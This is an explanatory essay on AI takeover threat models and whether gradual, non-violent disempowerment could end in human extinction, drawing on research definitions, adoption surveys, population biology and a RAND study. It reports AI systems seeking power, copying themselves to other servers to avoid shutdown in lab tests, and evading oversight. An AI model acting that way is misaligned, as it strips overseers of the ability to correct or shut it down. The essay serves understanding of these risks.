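# From disempowerment to extinction: whether non-violent AI failures can end humanity

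## How AI could fail without a war

A non-violent AI failure is a catastrophe that AI causes without a war or a campaign of killing. In the usual account, people hand work and decisions over to machines because the machines are faster or cheaper. Institutions come to depend on the machines and gradually stop serving the public. Eventually nobody can take back control. People may die in the process, for instance from hunger or unsafe water, though nobody set out to kill them.

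Researchers disagree about how a non-violent AI failure would end. Humanity could go extinct. Civilization could collapse and leave survivors who never rebuild it. Or humanity could live on, even comfortably, without any real say over its future, which researchers call permanent disempowerment. Public discussion tends to use one word for all three, usually "doom" or "extinction", so it rarely makes clear whether losing control would actually kill everyone.

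### Four basic terms

An AI system is aligned when it does what the people who build and use it mean it to do, and misaligned when it pursues something else. The newspaper Israel Hayom (2026) used a broader definition, in which misaligned systems pursue objectives "in ways that clash with or disregard human welfare". Suppose a couple tells a builder to finish their kitchen by Friday, and he meets the deadline by skipping the safety checks on the wiring. He means them no harm, but he followed their instruction while ignoring the requirements they thought too obvious to mention.

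Gaps like this open most easily where somebody has to measure success. A proxy objective is a measurable target that stands in for what people want and can diverge from it. For example, a call centre manager who wants satisfied customers but cannot observe satisfaction directly might reward short calls. Staff would then learn to cut off anybody with a complicated problem, so the average call would get shorter while customers got angrier. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, applies the idea to whole societies. AI systems that follow human directions faithfully could still lead a society to a bad outcome, because the measures of success they advance only roughly track what is good for people.

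Power-seeking is an AI system's pursuit of influence or resources as a means to its other goals. Heads of payroll and advertising departments have different goals, but both ask for more staff and try to protect their own posts from cuts, because a department needs people and money to achieve anything. An AI system can seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because it cannot finish its task once it is switched off. In laboratory tests, according to Israel Hayom, AI models have tried to copy themselves onto other servers to avoid a shutdown.

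A takeover has happened when AI systems hold effectively all power against human wishes, whether or not they used force to get it. A nephew who looks after his elderly aunt's affairs could similarly gain control over her without violence. He starts with her bills, then gets access to her account, then signs for the house. When she finally wants to dismiss him, the bank and the locksmith take their instructions from him.

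A thought experiment that journalists often retell combines all four ideas. A factory owner tells a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any person, to make as many paper clips as it can, and it turns all the matter on the planet into paper clips, including people. The number of clips is a proxy for what the owner wanted, the machine is misaligned with her, and it has to gather power and take over before it can convert the whole planet. It is hard to say whether this story counts as violent.

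### Where the non-violent cases begin and end

Whether an AI failure counts as non-violent depends on how it happens, regardless of how many people die. The scenarios that newspapers cover are often violent, such as an engineered disease or a machine that manipulates two nuclear powers into war. A failure is not necessarily violent because the system seeks power, since it might get everything it needs by earning money and making itself indispensable. Violent failures also don't require a power-seeking system, because a government could use a perfectly obedient one to help carry out a massacre.

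In the case furthest from war, humans lose their influence to more competitive machines "without any coordinated power-seeking", as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), two researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, argue in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that people might let this happen because no single change looks catastrophic. Unlike a war, which has a first day, a failure of this sort may have no date on which anyone would think to object. Moon and Boudreaux advise organizations and governments to track how many humans belong to the groups whose agreement determines decisions. They also advise organizations to check whether they could still restore human decision-making if they had to.

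Deaths by neglect and deaths by side effect are borderline cases of non-violent failure. 80,000 Hours imagines a stage at which the most powerful actors no longer address human needs at all, and people could die as a result. They could also die because machine-run industry had ruined their farmland. One way to sort such cases is to ask whether the plan depends on the deaths. Suppose everyone in danger could easily move away. A system taking land for factories would still achieve its goal, so the deaths were a side effect and the failure was non-violent. If a system poisons people because they might switch it off, the poison helps only if it stops them, so this is a campaign of killing. A siege can look like neglect to the people inside, but it is violent because the besieger withholds food so that they will starve or give in. The paper-clip machine's failure is non-violent if it paves over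 the fields and people go hungry, but violent if it collects people for their atoms.

The test is imperfect. It requires some knowledge of the system's aims, which the people dying may not have. It also counts a system as non-violent if it foresees a billion deaths and carries on regardless. Many people will find that word too gentle, but it describes how the deaths come about and isn't meant to excuse them. The distinction still affects how many people die, because a system that aims to kill has a reason to look for survivors, while a side effect kills only people within range of its physical cause.

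### How much people already delegate

The first step in the story, handing over work and decisions, is well under way. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) presents the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey of how organizations use AI. Among respondents from organizations with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent reported scaling AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organizations the figure stayed at 22 percent. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organization had decided not to buy some software because it could be built in-house with AI coding tools.

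Between April and June 2026, IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI. According to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 48 percent said that agents act across workflows, and 75 percent reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. Those delays suggest that people still check what many agents do before it takes effect. These checks take time, so a firm that drops them will move faster than one that keeps them.

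Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews that the company's economists conducted at 58 businesses using its model, Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around it. An AI company's customers are not a representative sample of the economy. But the reorganization probably matters more for the loss of control than the reduced hiring does, because it would be expensive to reverse. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) says AI agents are for now too unreliable for a sudden takeover, and he expects people to make them reliable mostly by rebuilding human work around them. He worries more about that rebuilding than about an AI rebellion.

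Much of this delegation is a good idea, which is part of the difficulty. Skorburg's example of a machine that people have good reason to trust is Waymo, the driverless taxi service. By June 2026 its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had on the same roads. But Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, mentions hikers who let an AI plan their trip and ended up stranded on a dangerous mountain. Hochman (2026), in *AI may not take over the world*, thinks the plausible danger is that people will give up their judgment in small steps, each time because the machine's answer looks better than their own.

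These figures don't show who could still overrule the AI systems. A company that runs hundreds of agents may still have people make every important decision, while one that runs only three may no longer know how to work without them. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-developed the formal model, asks how people would notice that they had begun to lose their agency.

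### Three outcomes under one word

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not describe how AI could cause extinction. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, listed disempowerment with misinformation and malicious use as an immediate risk, and spoke separately of future AIs that could threaten human existence.

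Others used "extinction" more loosely from the start. Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), in the New York Times, reported that more than 350 people had signed the extinction statement, and opened with the phrase "existential threat to humanity". In the research literature, "existential" also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects. *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects smarter-than-human AI to go very badly, forecasts an "unprecedented catastrophe" and cites the extinction statement in the next sentence. By 2025, Kulveit and colleagues were calling permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe in its own right. Hendrycks had earlier classed disempowerment, in some milder sense, as a present problem.

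The risk of human extinction from AI returned to the news in September 2026, as Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories to cooperate with each other, and countries to do the same, to pace the technology. Franzen worries more about people who use AI to oppress and kill other people.

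Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that "doom" means literal extinction to some people, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. But it then lists well-known people's estimates of p(doom), shorthand for the probability of doom, as if they all referred to the same event. Amodei's figure of 10 to 25 percent, for example, refers to a "catastrophic outcome", so readers can't tell from it how far he and Hubinger agree.

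Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, took the phrase in his title from the AI researcher Samuel Marks and asked which outcomes count as similarly bad. He treats risk as R = H × E × V, the product of the hazard, the valued thing exposed to it, and that thing's vulnerability to the hazard. Under this definition, human survival and freedom from domination are different exposures, so an argument that one is in danger does not show that the other is. Benthall illustrates this with Hinton's remark to the BBC that anyone curious about not being the top intelligence should "go ask a chicken". Chickens have no say in their future, but they are the most numerous bird on Earth, so they are a case of domination without extinction.

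Later that month, Barbara Ortutay and Kelvin Chan of the Associated Press surveyed the scenarios for a general audience in *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), carried by ABC News. They began with ways AI could "wipe out humanity" and discussed nuclear war and engineered disease at some length. They described misalignment as occurring without malice, when models act without authorization, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, and they reported the fear that it could lead to human extinction. Evading oversight is still far from causing extinction, and they quote Coxon's concession that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne told them that the arguments are unsound and belong to science fiction.

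A few days later, David Pogue's CBS News story *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* opened with humans losing control to computers, despite the killing in its headline. In October, his colleague Shaun Raviv wrote *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, an article entirely about gradual disempowerment, which one researcher in it calls "a civilization-scale problem". The non-violent case was therefore covered that autumn, though still as a kind of doom.

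Some people who build AI systems distinguish sharply between disempowerment and extinction. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who sees no alternative to permanent disempowerment under a ruling AI, which he hopes will be benevolent. He does not welcome this, but he finds it "still much better" than his greatest fear, that everybody might die.

His comparison makes sense only if disempowerment does not itself lead to everyone's death, and it is far from obvious whether it would. A RAND scientist, writing in Scientific American, started a research project from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed for AI to wipe them out with any tools it might have. If that is true of deliberate attack, we would expect it to be true of neglect, which involves no effort to kill anyone. But a side effect that alters the whole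 planet could reach people no attacker would ever find. We therefore need to know which routes, if any, lead from lost control to the death of every human. We also need to know what follows if none does, and how much worse extinction would be than a humanity that survives but never again decides anything important.

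## Extinction, unrecovered collapse and permanent disempowerment

Researchers' broad use of "existential" goes back to *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An existential risk affects everyone and is terminal, meaning that its victims either die or suffer damage they can never recover from. For one person, a life sentence in prison would be terminal in this sense. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

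Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, and only one of them, "bangs", involves the sudden extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity", his term for a society of technologically enhanced beings. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives in a form far narrower than what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", posthumanity arrives but slowly loses nearly everything that people value.

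The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It can happen through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Permanent disempowerment could be such a dystopia, though a humanity that lives comfortably but has no say doesn't obviously fit the description.

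Both philosophers use "humanity" to include more than our species. Ord explains, in a passage reproduced in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, that humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and that the word should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Under both definitions, our species could disappear without an existential catastrophe, and such a catastrophe could kill no one. The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) acknowledges that existential risk includes irrecoverable collapse and dystopia, but still uses the term interchangeably with extinction risk for its own purposes.

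### When a loss counts as permanent

Bostrom and Ord both require the loss to be permanent, and nobody can observe permanence. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. If humanity's potential is the best future still open to it, the dictatorship has destroyed none of that potential, since the best possible future is as good as it was before. Greaves thinks this is the wrong answer and argues that potential should mean expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their likelihood.

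Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. A free future has a value of 100, and a future under the dictatorship has a value of 5. With a 1% chance of escape, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6, although the best case is still worth 100. On this view, the takeover is an existential catastrophe even if people later escape from it.

Greaves also considers counting only the value people actually end up losing. By that measure, nobody living under the dictatorship could be sure that a catastrophe had happened. The same would be true of people living under AI systems, even if they had excellent evidence that humans would never regain their influence.

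### Evidence for each outcome

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask separately whether people are alive, whether they have a working civilization and whether they have any influence over it. This gives them three endpoints:

- **Human extinction:** no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- **Irreversible civilizational collapse:** humanity has permanently lost the capacity to keep or restore a viable civilization, and with it most of its long-term potential, although people may still be alive.
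- **Permanent human disempowerment:** people have permanently lost meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course, along with any realistic way to get it back. They may still be numerous and prosperous.

An argument that a catastrophe would cause human extinction has to account for the people hardest to reach. A catastrophe that killed billions but spared one village would not be extinction. A failure of electricity and food deliveries could kill most of a city, but it wouldn't explain the death of a herding family that relied on neither. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that a process able to wreck every global institution would still need another mechanism to eliminate the survivors.

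Other researchers use looser definitions. In the forecasting contest that *The Extinction Tournament* describes, "extinction" meant a human population below 5,000. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, write about "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. A looser definition is convenient for forecasters, since a few thousand scattered survivors might well die out, but using it means assuming that they would.

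To establish a collapse, a researcher would have to name the functions that matter, such as making fertilizer or running hospitals, measure how far they had fallen, and define what would count as restoring them. Sienicki and Sienicki don't require survivors to recreate today's institutions or technology. They also warn that a missed deadline proves little, because recovery might only be slow even if nobody had rebuilt after 500 years. To show that a collapse is permanent, a researcher would have to explain why survivors would remain unable to rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki's endpoint is the loss of the capacity to rebuild, which is slightly narrower than unrecovered collapse because it excludes survivors who could rebuild but never do.

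A claim of disempowerment requires evidence about what people can change. Few airline passengers could fly their plane, but the public can ground an airline through regulators and courts. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly ask whether people can, in practice, set important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. They don't expect people to supervise every machine or understand every component. Heavy dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough for permanent disempowerment. People must also have no realistic way to regain control, which is much harder to show.

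### Three ways to lose power

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three forms that disempowerment could take if AI systems seized power.

Domination is illegitimate power over other people. A basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but he doesn't dominate them, because they have agreed to this and benefit from it. An AI system that became rich and hired people at good wages is a harder case. If power is legitimate whenever it benefits the people under it, the system might not dominate its employees, but if legitimate power must be exercised for their sake, the system does dominate them, because it hired them for its own purposes.

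Incapacitation is the loss of the abilities needed to build a good life, such as finding food and shelter or forming friendships. It is close to what other researchers call absolute disempowerment. The well-paid employees have not suffered it, and their jobs might even have given them more control over their daily lives.

Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization. A person could be disenfranchised without noticing any change at home or at work. Of the three, it is the closest to permanent disempowerment, though Bales doesn't require it to last forever. Bales counts decisions made at the whim of a single dictator as human decisions, so a tyrant with obedient machines could take away everyone else's influence without disenfranchising humanity in Bales's sense. Greaves's dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe of this kind.

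### How one outcome can lead to another

The outcomes overlap because extinction ends human influence as well as human life. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore count extinction as one form of lost agency and the disempowerment of living people as another. Bales notes an odd exception in which humans might leave behind a plan that machines carry out after we are gone, so that in a sense we would still be directing civilization.

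One outcome can also make another more likely. Bales points out that disenfranchisement removes a safeguard against extinction, because people who want humanity to continue now make many important decisions. A collapse could leave the survivors too weak to take control back from machines that still worked. Survivors might also rebuild their towns and farms but still have no say, and so recover from the collapse but not from the disempowerment. Extinction doesn't have to come at the end of such a sequence, since something could kill everybody so quickly that nobody lived through a collapse.

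Because of these overlaps, multiplying the chances of avoiding each outcome can give the wrong chance of avoiding all three. Suppose that, after some AI failure, the chances of avoiding extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment are each 90 percent. Multiplying them gives a 73 percent chance of avoiding all three, but that assumes the risks are independent. The chance would be 90 percent if the three disasters always occurred together, and 70 percent if no two ever did. Sienicki and Sienicki add that estimates cannot be combined directly if they cover different periods or start from different events.

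### Greenblatt's definition of extinction

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt defines extinction precisely so that he can estimate its probability after an AI takeover. He counts an outcome as extinction only if every human in the universe is dead within 300 years of the takeover, as a result of it. He excludes cases where people make an informed choice to die out when they could have continued, or to turn themselves into very inhuman beings.

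Greenblatt uses "dead" in an unusual sense that includes anyone whom an AI system changes, without informed consent, into an extremely different person. One of his examples is a system that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. He would then count humanity as extinct, even though all 8 billion people might be physically healthy. His definition is broader than the biological one in a case like this, but narrower where people have chosen what happens to them.

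His definition of takeover also leaves out much of what might happen without a war. It covers misaligned systems that seize effectively all power, but not those that acquire it by paying or trading with humans in deals the systems largely keep. If people gradually handed over the economy through such deals and later died out, his estimate would not include their extinction.

### The last generation and the shelter

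Suppose that pollution from machine-run factories makes everyone alive today infertile. Nobody has died, but without a remedy the last person will be dead in about 120 years. This is functional extinction, which Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish from completed extinction because the step from one to the other depends on biology and on whatever medicine people still have. A new fertility treatment might save the species. If none arrived and a takeover had caused the pollution, Greenblatt's conditions would be met well over a century before their deadline.

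Greenblatt's time limit would affect whether the outcome counts as extinction if people could still have children but had too few. A population of 8 billion that halved every 30 years would still number about 8 million after three centuries, and would take about 1,000 years to fall to one person. His definition would classify this as survival, even if the takeover had made the decline inevitable, but with a limit of 2,000 years it would count as extinction.

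The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that humanity can end before the last human dies. By "humanity" she means human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can keep themselves alive but cannot rebuild the population. She argues that humanity has then ended, although the species still exists. She would also say humanity had ended if people became so dependent on technology that they lost their intelligence, even if billions of them were alive.

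Greenblatt raises the case of an AI system that cares about people only very slightly. It might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere, yet keep some humans alive in a shelter. If it kept 4,000 people alive, or one in every two million, Greenblatt would not call this extinction, because some people survived. Under the tournament's threshold, 4,000 survivors would count as extinction but 6,000 would not. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same future and report very different probabilities of extinction.

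The people in the shelter might be healthy and have children, so they need not be functionally extinct. Like a species that survives only in zoos, their population would last only as long as their keepers maintained the air and food supply. If they could never leave or take charge, they would also be permanently disempowered. Bostrom and Ord would call this an existential catastrophe whether there were 4,000 people or 6,000.

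### Minds copied to computers

An upload is a computer copy of a person's mind. In the successful version Bostrom describes, the copy keeps the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. The possibility of uploading affects forecasts of extinction because a machine with a slight concern for people might need fewer resources to run copies of them than to preserve their bodies.

If machines scanned every brain and no bodies survived, *Homo sapiens* would be biologically extinct, even if everyone had agreed to it. Greenblatt doesn't count an upload as a death if the person agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection, but he does if the person would still object. Since he defines extinction as everybody being dead, one willing person among 8 billion would prevent it, provided that person's copy survived.

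Finneron-Burns thinks humanity ends if uploads replace us, even if we consent and the uploads can do everything we can. Bostrom and Ord could accept the uploads as part of humanity, but they would still have reason to worry about who controlled the computers running them. A population of uploads that machines could pause or edit at will might have survived in Greenblatt's sense and still be permanently disempowered.

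### People who choose to end the species

Suppose instead that people gradually stop having children, and that the last of them die old and content. This is biological extinction, but Greenblatt doesn't count it as extinction if they made an informed choice and could have done otherwise. Greaves's best definition of existential catastrophe in terms of extinction covers the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth, with no exception for consent. She includes "premature" because humanity has to die out eventually, if only when the universe can no longer support life. If humanity chose to die out in 2300, its extinction would probably count as premature.

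Greenblatt doesn't say how informed the choice must be, or whether it must be collective. Couples who decide against children are deciding about their own lives, but a billion such decisions could end the species without anyone choosing that outcome. AI systems might also have shaped what these couples wanted, perhaps by offering companions who were easier to live with than a family. Bales points out that shaping people's beliefs and preferences is a way of exercising power over a civilization. If this influence makes the choice uninformed, the outcome would count as extinction rather than a voluntary ending, provided the other conditions hold.

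Some people might choose to alter their bodies and minds over several generations until they were no longer human, or to leave the world to AI systems they considered their heirs. Greenblatt's exception explicitly covers the first group, and it might cover the second if they had also chosen, with full information, to cease to exist. For Bostrom and Ord, neither outcome is necessarily a catastrophe. Greaves agrees that replacement is not necessarily a catastrophe if the successors are intelligent and sentient. She adds that even unconscious machines might be acceptable if they created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

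Finneron-Burns disagrees and considers intelligent life without humans no better than human extinction. She allows that it might make no difference to the universe which species writes music, but it might matter to us that humans do, because we feel a kinship with our own kind. A reader who accepts this will count a planned succession as the end of humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki classify biological extinction as existential because they assume it ends humanity's prospects. They accept that they would have to classify it differently if a successor could preserve those prospects.

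### A rich population that decides nothing

In the last case, everybody survives. People are healthy and wealthy, they vote every four years, and their parliament passes laws. But AI systems run the economy and the government offices, and a law takes effect only if it requires what those systems would have done anyway. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that formal authority can persist in this way after effective influence has disappeared.

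Parliament could test for the problem by ordering something that conflicts with the systems' objectives, such as closing half the data centres, and checking whether the centres close. Counting votes would not reveal it. One refusal would not prove permanent disempowerment, since people might be able to replace the systems or rebuild offices of their own. If people had permanently lost all such options, they would be permanently disempowered. In Bales's terms, they would be disenfranchised without being incapacitated.

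It is less clear that this would be an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues would say it was, because humanity would have permanently lost its influence. Under Greaves's approach, the answer depends on how much of the future's expected value has been lost. The loss might be small if the machines used the rest of the future as well as people would have, and nearly total if they kept the voters comfortable but used the future for something worthless, even though the voters' lives could be the same in both cases.

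## What it takes for the human species to die out

Extinction requires the death of all 8.2 billion or so people alive today. A disaster that killed 99 percent of them would still leave about 82 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
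| 99.999999% | 82 |

Cutting the world's population by 90% ten times in a row would bring it below one. The first cut would kill more than 7 billion people and the ninth only about 74. The ninth may still be harder to bring about, because the people who survived the first eight would be those least exposed to whatever killed everyone else, such as residents of remote islands, staff at polar stations and submarine crews.

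Extinction can also be less likely when survivors live apart. Suppose a catastrophe leaves 100 isolated groups, each with a 95 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. But if a single cause decides every group's fate, such as a sky too dark for crops anywhere, the chance could be close to 95 percent. An argument that a catastrophe would cause extinction therefore has to identify something the groups have in common.

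*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) expresses the chance that a given danger causes extinction as p = c × g × e. Here c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. If, for illustration, c and g are each one half and e is one in a thousand, then p is one in 4,000. Showing that AI will probably cause a global catastrophe establishes that c and g are high, but not how large e is.

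### When a group is too small to last

A catastrophe can cause human extinction without killing everyone, because a remaining population of a few thousand can die out on its own. Conservation biologists study this risk using the minimum viable population, the smallest population with a given chance of surviving for a given time. An estimate means little without both the chance and the time, since a group large enough to survive the next 50 years may be much too small to survive a thousand.

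Some small groups die out by chance. If a generation consists of six children, there is about a 3 percent chance that all six are the same sex, in which case the group dies out with them. With 50 children that chance is negligible. One drowned fishing crew or one failed harvest can also wipe out a village of 40, while a town of 4,000 would recover.

Inbreeding takes longer to do harm. Most people carry a few harmful gene variants that have little effect unless a child inherits the same one from both parents. In a small group, everyone soon becomes related, so more children inherit two copies, and more of them die young or cannot have children themselves. The group also loses genetic variation by chance, which leaves it less able to adapt to a new disease. If N people breed, the group loses about 1/(2N) of its variation per generation, so over ten generations a group with 50 breeders loses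 roughly 10 percent and a group with ten breeders loses about 40 percent. *Inevitable fates?* (Smith, Ewen and colleagues, 2026) describes how these effects reinforce one another. Inbreeding and lost variation shrink the population, and a smaller population then becomes inbred and loses variation faster. Biologists call this an extinction vortex.

The best-known thresholds are 50 and 500. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters in England and Wales, attributes them to Franklin, who in 1980 proposed 50 to prevent harm from inbreeding in the short term and 500 to preserve the variation a species needs to adapt in the long term. Some biologists now want to double both numbers, while others think the originals are sufficient.

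Franklin's 50 and 500 are effective population sizes rather than headcounts, as *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* explains. Effective population size is the size of an idealized breeding population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. Children, old people and adults who never have children add to the headcount but little to the effective size. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an average ratio of effective size to headcount of about one to ten across 102 species, and a suggestion that biologists multiply the effective size by five to ten to get a headcount. Franklin's 50 then becomes 250 to 500 living individuals, and his 500 becomes 2,500 to 5,000. This conversion accounts for much of the disagreement between estimates in the hundreds and those in the thousands. The rest comes from differences between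 species and methods. One set of estimates for 102 vertebrate populations had a median of 5,816 adults, while other researchers think that hundreds are generally enough.

A species that falls below a threshold can still survive. Smith and colleagues identified every bird and mammal species known to have dropped below 50 wild individuals since 1950. Of the 141 whose outcome they could assess, 39 have gone extinct, 69 still number fewer than 100, and 33 have recovered to 100 or more. The Mauritius kestrel recovered from four wild birds to several hundred, but has since declined to under 250. Seven of the recovered species had once survived only in captivity, including the European bison, which now numbers over 6,000.

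Conservationists intervened directly for 51 of the 141 species, for example by controlling predators or moving animals, and 31 of those recovered. Only two of the other 90 recovered. This was not an experiment, and conservationists may have chosen species they thought they could save, but the gap is very large. Human survivors would have no one to intervene for them, which makes them seem more like the 90. But conservationists helped the kestrel mostly by supplying food, shelter and protection and by managing its breeding, which people can do for themselves.

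The minimum number of survivors needed to restore the population is a matter of judgement. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) presents the researcher Luisa Rodriguez's view that as few as 300 could potentially be enough. She also expects catastrophes to hit some regions much less hard than others. Her research asks whether a collapse would lead "fairly directly" to extinction, which she describes as a first step. Whether the survivors could rebuild a civilization is a separate question.

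### Has humanity nearly died out before?

In 2023, geneticists used present-day genomes to estimate that only about 1,280 of our ancestors were breeding at any one time between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago, according to the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*. If they are right, a population within the range of the usual thresholds for long-term survival lasted more than 100,000 years without modern medicine or farming.

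The 2023 finding that the human population crashed about 900,000 years ago may not be right. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, note that the original team found the crash only in the ancestry of African populations. The ancestors of Africans and non-Africans separated less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash that old should appear in the ancestry of both. Deng and colleagues also simulated genetic data from a population history with only a mild decline and applied the 2023 method to it. The method produced a severe crash that was not in the simulated history. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, also reject the finding.

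The original team, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), defended their finding in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* by testing their method and their critics' method on a benchmark of ten billion simulations. They report that their method reliably recovers the crash from simulated data, while the critics' method misses it. The dispute is still unresolved, because a method that detects real crashes could also produce false ones.

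Even an undisputed crash would be weak evidence about our chances of surviving one. Any human population that fell to 1,280 and then died out has no living descendants for geneticists to study, so the record is biased towards populations that survived. *Brief Population Bottlenecks Are Beyond The Genetic Streetlight* finds that current methods cannot detect a bottleneck of just a few generations, so a disaster followed by a quick recovery could also go unnoticed.

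A species can survive a 99.7 percent decline in its effective population. Chan, Anderson and Hadly (2006), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Timing and Severity of a Population Bottleneck*, used ancient DNA to study a burrowing rodent in Patagonia whose effective population fell from about 95,000 females to fewer than 300 nearly 3,000 years ago. The species persisted for at least 2,000 years afterwards with very little genetic diversity. Rodents breed much faster than people, so we can't assume humans would survive a similar decline.

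### RAND's attempt to prove itself wrong

In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could get past these obstacles. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it by finding one. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a collapse of society as extinction.

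RAND researchers examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. They could not rule out disease, although communities that isolated themselves would be a serious obstacle. Deliberate heating came closest to refuting their hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's description of it as "a true extinction threat", but the researchers were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

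They concluded that extinction would not be plausible in any of the three cases "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and that even then the actor would face major constraints. An AI system would need to have extinction as an objective and control the physical systems that create the threat. It would also need to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep operating without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks an attempt would fail if the system lacked any of these, but he finds it plausible that somebody could build a system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

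The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that the study gives no reason why a future AI system would use only these three methods. The objection seems right. Finding three scenarios unconvincing cannot establish RAND's hypothesis, because a single convincing scenario would refute it.

Vermeer writes that none of the study's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. If every route to extinction required intent, non-violent extinction would be close to impossible, since nobody in such a failure is trying to kill humanity. But the study examined how an AI system might exploit three recognized threats, so it is not surprising that intent turned out to be necessary in its scenarios.

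The reason RAND gives in the heating case also covers fewer cases than its conclusion. According to The Sociable, the researchers thought that heating on this scale could not be unintentional because it would require hiding the work from human observers. Secrecy matters only while observers can act on what they see. Once people have lost control of industry, machines could heat the planet in full view as a by-product of ordinary production, without aiming at extinction. They would still need to control the physical plant and run it without human maintainers, and these are the two RAND requirements that carry over to non-violent routes.

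### Everywhere, or for long enough

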